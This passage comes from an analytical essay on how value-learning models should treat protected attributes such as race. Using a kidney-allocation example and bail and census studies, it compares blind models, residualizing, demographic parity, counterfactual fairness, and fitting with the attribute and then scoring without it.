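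Wang and colleagues also object that a survey about input features doesn't measure how a model uses them. This is a serious problem for value learning, because a model that gives life expectancy the weight people gave it has the same process fairness as one that gives it twice that weight.

### The defense from model multiplicity

Much of the Florida models' loss in accuracy came from leaving out age. Leaving out only the rejected attribute may reduce accuracy far less. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, argue that it often reduces accuracy by almost nothing and also narrows the gap between groups, measured as the difference in the share of each group that receives a positive classification.

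Model multiplicity means that models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and yet classify many individuals differently. This can happen because some cases are borderline. If someone has a 52 percent chance of earning a high income, predicting "yes" is right 52 percent of the time and predicting "no" is right 48 percent. Suppose that such people make up a tenth of the population. Switching the prediction from "yes" to "no" for all of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. But if they all belong to a group that makes up half the population, the switch lowers that group's selection rate by 20 points. Höltgen and Oliver prove a general upper limit on how much the predictions of two similarly accurate models can differ, and the limit rises with the number of people whose chances are near 50 percent.

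Including the attribute in a logistic regression, the kind of model that many value learners use, can make its predictions worse for borderline cases. The model adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone in a group, then converts the total into a probability. An amount that raises a prediction from 90 to 95 percent, where the outcome is hardly in doubt, raises one near the cutoff from 50 to 68 percent.

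Höltgen and Oliver used US census data from New York to predict who earned at least $50,000, first from education alone and then from education and sex. In the model that included sex, the cutoff was the equivalent of an associate's degree for men and a master's degree for women. It classified 47.7 percent of men and 21.2 percent of women as high earners. The education-only model had one cutoff for everybody and classified 38.9 percent of men and 44.9 percent of women as high earners. The share was higher for women because more of them had advanced degrees. Accuracy was 70.0 percent for the model that included sex and 69.9 percent for the education-only model.

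The pattern held in larger tests on two sets of US census data, each with more than a million people, and on records of 69,372 Swiss job seekers. The tests used logistic regressions and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees to make a prediction. Removing the protected attribute never reduced accuracy by as much as 1 percent, and it reduced the gap between groups by 15 to 80 percent. The gap shrank most for sex, and by only around 20 percent for race in the census data.

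The paper also reconstructs a disputed Austrian system for allocating job training, which has not gone into use. The system was to withhold training from people with the worst prospects, and its published model counted being a woman as a disadvantage in itself. It would have excluded 5 percent of women and 3 percent of men. Using the Swiss records as a substitute, Höltgen and Oliver found that a decision-tree model given gender excluded 8.3 percent of women and 3.9 percent of men. Without gender, the figures were 6.1 and 4.5 percent, and the model's AUC for predicting who would find work fell only from 0.700 to 0.697.

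This is good evidence that a model can leave the attribute out with little loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence that leaving it out is the best policy. Multiplicity means that many models have similar accuracy, and the blind one need not have the smallest gap. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that retraining a model produces substantial variation in the gap, so a developer could keep retraining and pick the best result, though measuring the gap would require data on the attribute. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, argue on theoretical grounds for keeping sensitive variables in the model. Höltgen and Oliver do not compare blind models with other remedies, and they warn against dropping protected attributes by default, since including them may do more good than harm in some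 health settings.

Accuracy also means something different in their tests, because their models predict facts, such as whether a person found a job, while a value learner predicts judgments. If the people choosing between kidney patients penalize a group without meaning to, a model that predicts their choices slightly less accurately may describe their values better.

### The gap between the kidney patients

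In the kidney example, deleting A reduced the average gap from 0.90 to 0.50 when the model used life expectancy alone, and to 0.73 when it also used the postal code.

Defenders of the view can reply that the 0.73 comes from a different rule, which deletes what people reject and keeps everything else. Their own rule admits only what people accept, and hardly anyone accepts postal code as a reason to give someone a kidney. A model that used it would have a process fairness close to zero. Much of the criticism of blind models is about features like postal code, which nobody endorsed and which were included because they were in the data.

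The remaining 0.50 consists of 0.40 from the weight people themselves give life expectancy and 0.10 from omitted-variable bias. The view's defenders should openly accept the 0.40, because it follows from a factor people endorsed, at the weight they gave it.

It is hard to see why people should also accept the extra 0.025 per year that the fitted model gives life expectancy. Their endorsement of life expectancy supports the weight they actually gave it, 0.10 per year, and not the model's 0.125. A factor's correlation with a rejected attribute doesn't cancel the reason for using the factor, but there is no reason behind the extra weight. An auditor can't find the problem by reading the list of inputs, which is the same at either weight. Equal treatment of patients with equal life expectancies also holds at either weight, so it can't justify the larger one.

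The extra weight would be harmless if life expectancy were the only factor and the highest scores always won, because multiplying every score by 1.25 leaves the order unchanged. It matters once life expectancy is weighed against another factor. Suppose people also give 0.20 points for each year on the waiting list, and that waiting time is unrelated to both group and life expectancy. At the weights people chose, a patient with 8 expected years must have waited 2 years longer than a patient with 12 to get the same score. In the blind model, the required difference is 2.5 years. Every patient with a short life expectancy faces this longer wait, whichever group they belong to, because of a penalty that people said they did not want.

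European insurance rules distinguish between factors in a similar way. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) still allow factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right." A car's engine size qualifies, even if men drive more powerful cars, but the driver's height or weight does not. The guidelines do not discuss how much a permitted factor may count. But if engine size is permitted because of the risk it carries in its own right, that does not justify any extra weight it gains when an insurer removes sex from the model and refits it.

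Some defenders will tolerate the extra weight for practical reasons. Žliobaitė's repair, fitting the model with the attribute and then replacing it with a constant, requires data that a blind system was supposed to do without. The repair can also be unreliable. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, finds that when correlations are pervasive, models fitted this way can select different features and so produce different disparities. Even if it were practical, the repair would violate a strict version of the process reading, because it uses race at one stage of building the system.

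A better option for them is to hide the attribute from both the respondents and the model, as Freedman and colleagues did with race. Respondents who never learn a patient's group are less able to penalize it, and without that penalty life expectancy gets no extra weight. If this works, the weight on life expectancy falls to 0.10 and the gap to 0.40 without anyone collecting data on race. Respondents may still guess a patient's group from details such as drinking habits or health problems, so the profiles need careful design. The method doesn't work for a system that learns from old loan or bail decisions, because the officials who made them had often met the applicant or defendant in person.

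## Removing every trace of the attribute

Life expectancy leaves a gap of 0.40 between the two groups of kidney patients, even at the weight people chose for it. Defenders of the blind model accept that gap, but people who favor the outcome reading think it violates the instruction that group membership should not count.

On their view, someone who rejects race as a basis for a decision objects to how the decision affects people. A patient who goes without a kidney is no better off if the model used a postal code instead of race. Such a model follows only the wording of the instruction, much as redlining can exclude people by race without mentioning it.

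Life expectancy is harder to dismiss than a postal code, because people said that life expectancy should count. But they didn't say how much, so a model can reduce its influence and still follow their instruction. The instruction that race should not count is stricter, because giving race any weight violates it. If the two instructions conflict, it makes sense to give life expectancy less weight.

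Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, reconstruct a moral argument for the same conclusion. It starts from the premise that it is unfair for people to be disadvantaged by things they are not responsible for. That rules out measurement bias, such as penalizing a group because a test understates its members' abilities. But people are no more responsible for the schools and doctors they grew up with, so the effects of those circumstances, such as a life expectancy shortened by poor medical care, seem to need correcting too. The paper calls these effects life's bias.

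The data used in bail decisions are suspect. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, cite evidence that US police arrest Black drug users at several times the rate of white drug users, although both groups use drugs at about the same rate. A record of prior arrests therefore reflects both policing and behavior, and nobody can say exactly how much it reflects each. They think the reasonable course is to assume that risk does not differ by race and to remove all information about race from the data.

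### Subtracting the group average

The simplest way to remove every trace of an attribute is residualizing, which replaces each factor with the difference between a person's value and the average for that person's group. An analyst regresses every feature on the attribute and keeps the residuals, the part the attribute can't predict. Fairlearn, a popular Python package, includes the method, and *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) applies it using an estimate of the attribute instead of its actual value.

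For the kidney patients, the new factor is

E* = E − (average of E in the patient's group)

The average E* in each group is now 0, so the gap between the groups is 0. The omitted-variable bias also disappears. Because E* does not correlate with A, fitting people's scores to E* gives a weight of 1.6 / 16 = 0.10, the same weight people gave life expectancy.

The drawback is that this changes how patients rank. A patient with A = 1 and 9 expected years is a year above that group's average, while a patient with A = 0 and 11 expected years is a year below the other group's average, so the patient with 9 years now ranks ahead of the patient with 11.

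| Rule | Average gap | Probability of choosing the patient with A = 0 and 11 years over the patient with A = 1 and 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Blind model with life expectancy only | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Life expectancy at the weight people gave it | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Residualized life expectancy | 0 | 0.45 |

In a typical case, 100 patients from each group compete for 100 kidneys, which go to the patients with the highest scores, and survival follows a bell curve within each group. Ranking by life expectancy gives 69 kidneys to patients with A = 0 and 31 to patients with A = 1. Residualizing gives 50 to each group, so 19 kidneys move from the first group to the second. The patients who gain them would survive 9 years on average, compared with 11 for the patients who lose them. The recipients' total expected survival falls from about 1,358 years to 1,319, or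 by 3 percent.

Residualizing removes correlation, but a feature can be uncorrelated with an attribute and still reveal it. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) explains that residualizing guarantees full independence only if the residuals and the attribute jointly follow a normal distribution, which is impossible when the attribute has only two values. The postal code in the kidney example averages 0.1 where A = 0 and 0.9 where A = 1. Subtracting these averages leaves −0.1 or 0.9 for patients in the first group and 0.1 or −0.9 for patients in the second. A linear model can't exploit this, but a decision tree could use these values to identify every patient's group, which it could not do from the original postal code.

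Johndrow and Lum avoid the problem by matching ranks instead of averages. A defendant whose prior arrests put him at the 80th percentile of his racial group gets the number of arrests at the 80th percentile of all defendants. The method breaks ties at random. Adjusting each feature separately is not enough, because a combination of features can reveal race even when none does so alone. They therefore adjust the features one after another, each time taking into account race and the features already adjusted.

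Johndrow and Lum tested this on the Florida defendants assessed with COMPAS, predicting who would be rearrested within two years. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, and the distributions of predicted risk became almost identical across races. Among people who were not rearrested, the share wrongly classified as likely to be rearrested fell from 24 to 18 percent for Black defendants, but rose from 13 to 22 percent for white defendants and from 12 to 19 percent for Hispanic defendants. It is unclear whether the new errors are really errors, since they are defined by rearrest, a measure Johndrow and Lum distrust.

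### Demanding equal outcomes

Instead of adjusting the inputs, a developer can set a condition on the results. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires that

P(chosen | A = 0) = P(chosen | A = 1)

US employment guidelines contain a looser version, a rule of thumb that an employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires from one group at less than four fifths of the rate for another. Ranking the kidney patients by life expectancy would fall well short of that standard, because patients with A = 1 get kidneys at 45 percent of the rate for patients with A = 0.

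Parity doesn't determine which members of a group should be chosen. A program could satisfy it by ranking patients with A = 0 carefully and choosing the other 50 patients at random. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) therefore also require that the order of people within each group stay the same. Residualizing life expectancy preserves this order because everyone in a group gains or loses the same number of years.

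Whether parity is the right demand depends partly on why the groups differ. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) contrasts two assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get," is that the data describe people accurately, in which case parity treats similar people differently for no good reason. The second, "we're all equal," is that the groups do not really differ and any difference in the data comes from bias. The second assumption might be defensible for arrest records, but the kidney patients' life expectancies really do differ, so a defender of parity has to argue that the difference is unjust.

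Hertweck and colleagues doubt that an unjust origin is enough reason to equalize a difference between groups. They imagine a severe congenital disorder that pollution makes more common in a poorer group, because discrimination has confined its members to neighborhoods near chemical factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly which children need it. Members of the poorer group therefore get the treatment more often. Equalizing the rates would mean denying it to a child who needs it or giving it to one who doesn't, so nobody has reason to want equal rates, even though the difference began with an injustice.

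Kidneys are different because there are too few of them, and almost any ranking leaves someone with a complaint. In a closer example from the paper, rescue drones sent out after a flood save the most lives if they go to the crowded city, where most members of one group live, and neglect the suburbs, where most members of the other live. No injustice led people to live where they do. Hertweck and colleagues still think everyone has an equal claim to rescue, and they favor a compromise between saving the most lives and giving the groups equal chances.

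Residualizing allows such a compromise. Subtracting only half the difference between the group averages would reduce the kidney patients' gap to 0.20, and the patient with 9 years would tie with the patient with 11.

### How neural networks reach parity

A common way to train a neural network for parity is to add a penalty that grows with the difference between the groups' average predictions. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) found that networks trained this way often reach parity by detecting race or gender internally and treating the groups differently. Such a network can still appear to satisfy both the process reading and the outcome reading, because it reaches parity and doesn't take the attribute as an input.

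They trained image classifiers on face photographs to predict one attribute, such as whether a person is smiling, with parity for a second, protected attribute, such as gender. For each of 72 pairs of attributes, they trained networks with 12 different penalties and checked how well a linear classifier could read the protected attribute from the network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to read, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. When the networks predicted whether a photograph was labeled "attractive," gender became readable with 98 percent accuracy.

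To see whether the networks used this information, the researchers built a model with two outputs, one for the task and one for the protected attribute. A weighted sum of the two reproduced the decisions of a network trained for parity about as well as a retrained copy of that network would have. The researchers then replaced each person's gender output with a typical value for the other gender. In the networks closest to parity, this changed about 30 percent of decisions, while retraining with a different random starting point changed about 7 percent. The effect was small where the penalty had barely narrowed the gap between groups, as it had for smiling.

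One reason to expect this is an earlier proof, cited by Lohaus and colleagues, that the most accurate way to keep disparity within a given limit is to use a different cutoff for each group. In the kidney example, residualizing amounts to a cutoff of 12 expected years where A = 0 and 8 where A = 1. Two patients with 10 expected years each would get different results solely because of their group.

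Someone who holds the process reading will regard this as the very thing they rejected. US employment law has a similar rule. A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act bans different cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex, even to remedy a disparity. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that such networks are probably unlawful in many US settings, and they want the law changed to permit them. They stress that some parity methods may not work this way.

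### Representations that hide the attribute

Fair representation learning is meant to stop a network from detecting the attribute at all. A representation is the set of numbers a network computes from its input before making a prediction. In the usual version, a second network is trained to predict the attribute from these numbers, while the first is trained to make those predictions fail. Lohaus and colleagues did not test such methods and do not expect their findings to apply to them, though earlier layers of a network might still contain information about the attribute.

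Researchers introduced this approach in 2013 to achieve demographic parity, and have since used it to make predictions more accurate for disadvantaged groups. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) prove that this second use cannot work when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Ordinary training picks up group information only if it helps to predict the target, so removing it makes a difference only if it was useful in training. If the distribution is the same, that information is also useful in testing, and removing it makes predictions less accurate.

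The proof does not cover the case where the training data contain a bias that the test data lack. The researchers studied this case in 660 training runs on chest X-rays and images of skin and eyes. They biased the training data against one group by corrupting some of its images, leaving out some of its cases, or changing some of its labels, then tested the models on unaltered data. Hiding the attribute improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the images were corrupted and the group was easy to identify. It helped little against missing cases or changed labels, and it made predictions much worse for everyone when the group was hard to identify.

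Which case applies to a value learner depends on what it is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict the choices people actually make, hiding the attribute can only make it less accurate. The method might help if the target is instead what people would choose without penalizing a group, because the training data then contain a bias that the target lacks. But the half-point penalty on A most resembles the false labels, and the method did little to correct those. Jones and colleagues worked with medical images, so the results might differ for choices between patients.

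Hiding the attribute would also suppress the 0.40 that comes from life expectancy itself. Jones and colleagues treated every group difference they created as spurious. But they note that diseases can legitimately be more common in one population than another, and that someone who knows the field has to decide which differences are fair.

### Counterfactual fairness

The methods so far have compared groups. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) propose that each individual decision must be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to a different group. Everything that follows from group membership can change too, so a patient's life expectancy may be different in the imagined case.

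Formally, let X be a person's observed features, A the attribute and U the background causes that the attribute does not affect. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person, with the same observed features and actual group. Computing the right-hand side takes a causal model and three steps. Suppose that, for the kidney patients,

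E = 12 − 4A + U

Take the patient with A = 1 and 9 expected years.

1. Infer the background causes from what is known about the person (abduction). Here 9 = 12 − 4 + U, so U = 1.
2. Set the attribute to its other value (action). A becomes 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it (prediction). Life expectancy becomes 12 + 1 = 13 years.

A score of 0.10E would rise from 0.9 to 1.3, so it is not counterfactually fair. A score that uses only U would stay the same. In this model U equals E*, so residualizing is counterfactually fair. The calculation also gives a reason to rank the patient with 9 years first, because if both patients had belonged to the group with A = 0, that patient would have had 13 years and the other 11.

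Kusner and colleagues also show how leaving out an attribute can create unfairness. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and cause more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. Including race in a linear model fixes this, because the model can then separate the effect of race on car choice from the effect of aggression.

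The paper's main test used records of 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades from test scores and earlier grades. One of its two fair models used only the part of those scores and grades that race and sex did not predict. Its typical error was 0.918, against 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that included them. The other fair model inferred each student's underlying knowledge and had an error of 0.929. The first-year grades may carry the same bias as the earlier grades and test scores, so some of the lost accuracy may only be a failure to reproduce that bias.

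Even if residualizing satisfies both parity and counterfactual fairness, researchers disagree about whether the two standards are equivalent. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that they "basically" are, because anyone with a prediction that satisfies parity can construct a causal model in which it is also counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), a co-author of the 2017 paper, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the causal model has to describe the world and can't be chosen to suit the prediction. Silva gives an example in which scores standardized within each group satisfy parity but are not counterfactually fair.

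The reply matters for the kidney patients because the equation for E assumes that a patient one year above average in one group would also have been one year above average in the other. If the two positions are unrelated, the patient with 9 years would have had 12 years on average, not 13. Both assumptions fit the same data, and no experiment could distinguish them, as Silva points out for a similar pair of models. If poor medical care took eight years from some patients and none from others, residualizing would still add four years for each of them.

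It is also unclear what changing a person's race would involve. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how close each is to the real one. A patient of another race might have had different parents, a different neighborhood and a different disease. Kusner and colleagues answer that race is shorthand for many more specific causes, some of which researchers can vary, such as the names on job applications. They also mention path-specific versions of their standard, which would permit some of an attribute's effects.

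Every method here needs the attribute at some stage. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, group and counterfactual fairness measures do not apply directly when records of the attribute are incomplete.

### Nine years against eleven

People who endorsed life expectancy would probably object to giving the kidney to the patient with 9 years. If they didn't know the patients' groups, those who think longer survival should count would have a reason to choose the patient with 11 years. Learning the groups reverses the answer, even though they had said the groups should not matter.

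Defenders of the ranking reply that the four-year difference may be unjust. If one group dies younger because it had worse doctors, then counting years disadvantages its members again. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) suggests that parity may make sense if unjust circumstances caused the difference and the remedy doesn't harm the group that is worse off. The kidney patients could meet both conditions, since patients with A = 1 would get 50 kidneys instead of 31.

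The public dislikes unequal lifespans. A systematic review of UK research, *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, found aversion to gaps in life expectancy in 11 of 15 studies, and the aversion was stronger when the groups were social classes than when they had neutral labels. In *Perceived health inequalities*, the typical respondent in both the UK and the US wanted people in different occupations to live equally long, though fewer Americans wanted full equality. But people can want the gap closed without wanting kidney allocation to close it. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe corrective justice as a matter between a wrongdoer and a victim, and the patient with 11 years, who would lose out here, has wronged nobody.

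Gender is an awkward case for the reply because people reject gender as firmly as race, and women live longer than men. Tsuchiya and Williams (2005), in *A "fair innings" between the sexes*, note that women in the lowest social class often live at least as long as men in the highest. Removing every trace of gender from life expectancy would move kidneys from women to men who would survive for less time. A defender who finds that wrong could residualize only by race, on the ground that only the racial gap is unjust. But that requires a judgment about what caused each gap, and group averages don't show the causes.

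## Keeping only the weight a factor earns by itself

Residualizing life expectancy moves kidneys to patients who would survive for less time with them. Deleting group membership leaves life expectancy with a quarter more weight than people gave it. The third view is meant to avoid both results by keeping each endorsed factor at the weight people gave it and removing only the extra weight the factor gains by standing in for a disavowed attribute. This partly follows both instructions, because life expectancy still counts and group membership affects the score only through the difference in life expectancy.

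### Fitting with the attribute, scoring without it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed the method for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for something. Rules often prohibit the use of race, gender or age in such models, while people argue over features that correlate with them, such as postal codes and credit scores. The two economists wanted to remove proxy effects without losing all the accuracy that the disputed features provide. Their procedure has two steps:

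1. Fit the model using every feature, including the disavowed attribute.
2. Score each case with the resulting weights and the person's own values for everything except the attribute. For the attribute, use the population average for everyone.

For the kidney patients, the first step recovers the score behind people's choices, 0.10E − 0.50A. The postal code gets a weight of zero because it doesn't help to predict the choices once A is in the model. Half the patients have A = 1, so the second step gives

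score = 0.10E − 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.10E − 0.25

The constant cancels whenever we compare two patients, and the average gap is 0.10 × 4 = 0.40.

The order of the steps matters because a model that includes A estimates the weight on life expectancy from differences between patients in the same group, while a model fitted without A also relies on differences between the groups, which reflect the penalty. When both patients in a pairwise choice belong to the same group, A cancels out of the difference between their scores, so a researcher could also get 0.10 by fitting the model only to same-group pairs.

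The table shows who would get 100 kidneys if 100 patients from each group competed for them and the highest scores won.

| Rule | Average gap | Kidneys for patients with A = 0 | Kidneys for patients with A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | 0.90 | 87 | 13 |
| Blind model with life expectancy and postal code | 0.73 | 79 | 21 |
| Life expectancy at its own weight | 0.40 | 69 | 31 |
| Residualized life expectancy | 0 | 50 | 50 |

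The researcher needs A to fit the model, so the method isn't blind. But it treats people more alike than the blind model in the table does, because two patients with the same life expectancy get the same score wherever they live. The patient with 11 expected years still ranks ahead of the patient with 9, whatever their groups, so the method doesn't aim for parity either.

A blind model that used only life expectancy would also give 31 kidneys to patients with A = 1. The two methods differ only when they weigh life expectancy against another factor, such as waiting time.

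### Bail in New York City

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) applied the procedure to bail decisions in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They analyzed 264,379 cases in which a Black or white man was released before trial, and predicted whether he would miss a court date, the only risk New York law let judges consider when they set bail. The inputs included age, the current charge, past convictions, past failures to appear and average income in the county of arrest, all of which correlated with race.

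About 16 percent of the Black defendants and 10 percent of the white defendants missed a court date. In a model that included race, being Black added 3.5 percentage points to a defendant's predicted risk. When Yang and Dobbie left race out, the weights on other inputs shifted. For example, a drunk-driving charge, which was three times as common among white defendants, lowered predicted risk by 6.4 points in the model with race and by 7.2 points in the model without it.

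They then simulated a policy of releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black defendants as a share of those released | Share of those released who miss a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Race used in fitting and scoring | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race used in fitting, then held constant | 70.4% | 8.40% |

Black men made up 76 percent of the sample. Yang and Dobbie roughly estimate that, across the whole city, holding race constant instead of leaving it out would have led to the release of 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years and to 76 more failures to appear. The difference shrinks as the release rate rises and nearly disappears at 90 percent.

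Leaving race out had therefore already removed most of the weight on it. A rough calculation from Yang and Dobbie's published averages and weights suggests that the blind model kept only about a tenth. For the kidney patients, a blind model that has their postal codes keeps two thirds of the penalty. The procedure is worth using mainly where the remaining features predict the omitted attribute well.

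Yang and Dobbie also tried fitting the model only to white defendants and applying the weights to everyone. They reasoned that if biased policing distorts Black defendants' records, white defendants' records may be a better guide to what a prior conviction means. The results were similar, but some weights changed a good deal. Ten more years of age lowered predicted risk by 2.6 points in the full model but by only 1.2 in the model fitted to white defendants. This complicates the view, because it means a factor may not have a single weight of its own. If people care more about life expectancy when they choose between patients with A = 0 than between patients with A = 1, a researcher has to decide which weight, or which average of the two, to use for everyone.

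The New York data also leave out the men who stayed in jail, who had no chance to miss a court date. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) addresses this by using the nearly random assignment of bail judges. Its method also has a different aim, which is to remove differences in the inputs between people who would behave the same way if released. A value learner has no objective outcome to check judgments against, so it could not easily copy this method.

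### Why the method suits a value learner

In New York, race helped predict who would miss court, so ignoring it made the predictions slightly worse. Someone who cares only about missed court dates could object. The objection is much weaker for a value learner, because the unwanted influence is in the judgments the system copies. People choose the average patient with A = 0 over the average patient with A = 1 with probability 0.71, and the corrected model does so with probability 0.60. The corrected model predicts people's choices less accurately because it leaves out a penalty they said they didn't want.

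Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to measure indirect bias and then correct for it, but they don't give a formula for the correction. Pope and Sydnor's procedure supplies one, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

As Yang and Dobbie describe it, Pope and Sydnor sort features into socially acceptable, socially unacceptable and contentious ones. Yang and Dobbie avoid this sorting because people disagree about where each feature belongs. A value learner can base it on information that most models lack, a survey that asks people what should and shouldn't count. If people turned out to penalize certain neighborhoods for their own sake, the postal code would get its own weight, and the researcher could hold the postal code constant along with A.

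The correction works only if the fitted model includes every factor people endorsed. Suppose the researcher forgot to record life expectancy. A would then stand in for it, and holding A constant would remove the whole gap, including the 0.40 that people accept. The same would happen on a smaller scale if respondents knew that transplants succeed less often in one group and the model had no measure of success.

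### Collecting the attribute

The most common complaint is that the method uses the very information people want kept out. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables as a possible remedy for proxy discrimination, but Yang and Dobbie quote the pair's reservation that the process "explicitly discriminates with respect to membership in a legally protected group." Lenders also face a practical obstacle, because US credit rules generally bar them from asking applicants about their race.

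Yang and Dobbie reply that the method uses race only to estimate the weights and never to distinguish between two defendants. They think US courts should allow this, as they allow the census to record race, though no court had settled the matter. In 2020 they knew of nobody who used the method. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission may have come close. According to an interim report, its risk scale omits race and county, but the analysis behind the scale controlled for both.

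The complaint is easier to answer for a value learner that uses surveys, because the patients in the survey are invented and the researcher can assign each one to a group without collecting anybody's data. When the model scores real patients, it uses the same value of A for all of them, so the hospital doesn't need to supply each patient's actual value. The complaint still fully applies to a system that learns from past loan or bail decisions, which needs the race of real applicants and defendants. Someone who thinks race should play no part at any stage will reject the method in both cases.

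Showing race in a survey also has a drawback, because respondents may hide a bias they would act on elsewhere. The fitted penalty on A would then be too small to match their real decisions, although the weight on life expectancy could still be right.

### When the weights are hard to separate

To give life expectancy its own weight, the model has to tell its influence apart from that of group membership. This gets harder as the two become more closely related. In a linear model,

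variance of the estimated weight = (variance if the factor were unrelated to the other features) × 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the factor's variation, not the attribute's, that the other features account for. The multiplier 1 / (1 − R²) is the variance inflation factor.

For the kidney patients, group membership accounts for 20 percent of the variation in life expectancy, so the variance of the estimated weight rises by a factor of only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. With an R² of 0.9, the variance is ten times as large as it would be if the features were unrelated, and the standard error, the typical size of the estimation error, is 3.2 times as large. Suppose a survey would have estimated the weight of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02 if the features were unrelated. The standard error becomes 0.063, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.22. Because this interval includes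 zero, the researcher could no longer rule out that life expectancy has no weight of its own. With an R² of 1, the data would contain no information about how to divide the weight between life expectancy and group membership.

More data helps here, unlike with omitted-variable bias, though at an R² of 0.9 it takes ten times as many independent judgments to restore the original precision. A survey designer can avoid needing the extra data by breaking the correlation, which researchers who study past decisions can't do. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest varying life expectancy independently of age and health to learn which of them people care about. A designer could do the same with life expectancy and group membership by giving the invented patients in both groups the same mix of long and short life expectancies. Then R² is zero, and both the variance inflation and the omitted-variable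 bias disappear, the latter because A no longer correlates with anything else in the survey.

Correlation also causes trouble for methods that select features automatically. Gillis's warning about unstable results concerns the lasso, a form of regression that sets the weights of less useful features to zero. In some training samples the lasso kept race, and in others it dropped race and relied on the correlated features, in which case holding race constant does nothing.

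Yang and Dobbie reply that the analyst can first residualize every input by race, then use the adjusted inputs for both fitting and prediction. This keeps race from being selected, but it also changes the method. Scoring the kidney patients by residualized life expectancy closes the gap entirely, whereas their original procedure leaves 0.40. In a linear model, the analyst can get the intended result by fitting with residualized inputs and scoring with the original ones, but it is less clear what to do with a more complicated model. It seems better to exempt race from the lasso's selection, so that race always stays in the fit.

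### Attributes nobody recorded

The procedure removes the influence of only the attributes that the researcher included. Suppose that half the patients in each group are poor, that poor patients can expect to live 2 years less, and that people take 0.30 points off for poverty. If the model includes A but not poverty, life expectancy gets a weight of 0.109 instead of 0.10. People in the Duke surveys rejected wealth as firmly as race, so they would not want poverty to affect the weight either. An analyst who looked only at the two groups would have no reason to suspect that the weight was too high.

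A feature that correlates with the missing attribute can partly solve the problem. If the researcher has postal codes but no record of A, the fitted score is 0.1103E − 0.367P. Holding P constant at its average leaves 0.1103E and a gap of 0.44. This is much smaller than the gap of 0.73 from using the postal code to score patients, and smaller than the 0.50 from never collecting it. A feature that nobody wants in the decision can therefore be useful in fitting the model. How much it helps depends on how closely it correlates with the attribute.

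Other researchers try to infer the missing attribute. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* assumes that some features follow different distributions in several hidden groups. An algorithm starts with a guess about each group, estimates each person's probability of belonging to each one, uses those probabilities to refine its description of the groups, and repeats until the results settle. Since irrelevant features can spoil the estimate, the method tries candidate features separately and keeps the estimate that leads to the most accurate predictions or the smallest gap between the inferred groups. It then subtracts from each input the part that the estimated probabilities predict. In tests that included income data and the COMPAS records, this substantially reduced disparities with a modest loss of accuracy.

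For a value learner, this approach has two weaknesses. Residualizing removes the accepted 0.40 along with the rest, though a researcher could instead include the estimated probabilities in the fit and then hold them constant. The harder problem is that the inferred groups may not be the ones people had in mind. The algorithm might separate smokers from nonsmokers, or it might find nothing useful. The average life expectancies of the two groups of kidney patients are only one standard deviation apart, so a graph of everyone's life expectancy would have a single peak and no visible sign of two groups. Even someone who knew both distributions exactly could guess a patient's group correctly only 69 percent of the time.

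### The gap that remains

People who favor the outcome reading will point out that patients with A = 1 still get only 31 of the 100 kidneys. Yang and Dobbie face the same complaint about bail, because Black defendants with longer records still get higher risk scores on average. Yang and Dobbie answer that a racial gap is not unwarranted once a model has removed the direct and proxy effects of race, and that US law does not require racial balance.

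That answer is partly a matter of definition, and it is weakest where the accepted factor is a product of discrimination. The procedure corrects the weight on a prior conviction but takes the number of convictions as given. Yang and Dobbie concede that prior records may reflect biased policing, and they know of no systematic way to correct for it. Their best suggestion is to look for inputs without this flaw.

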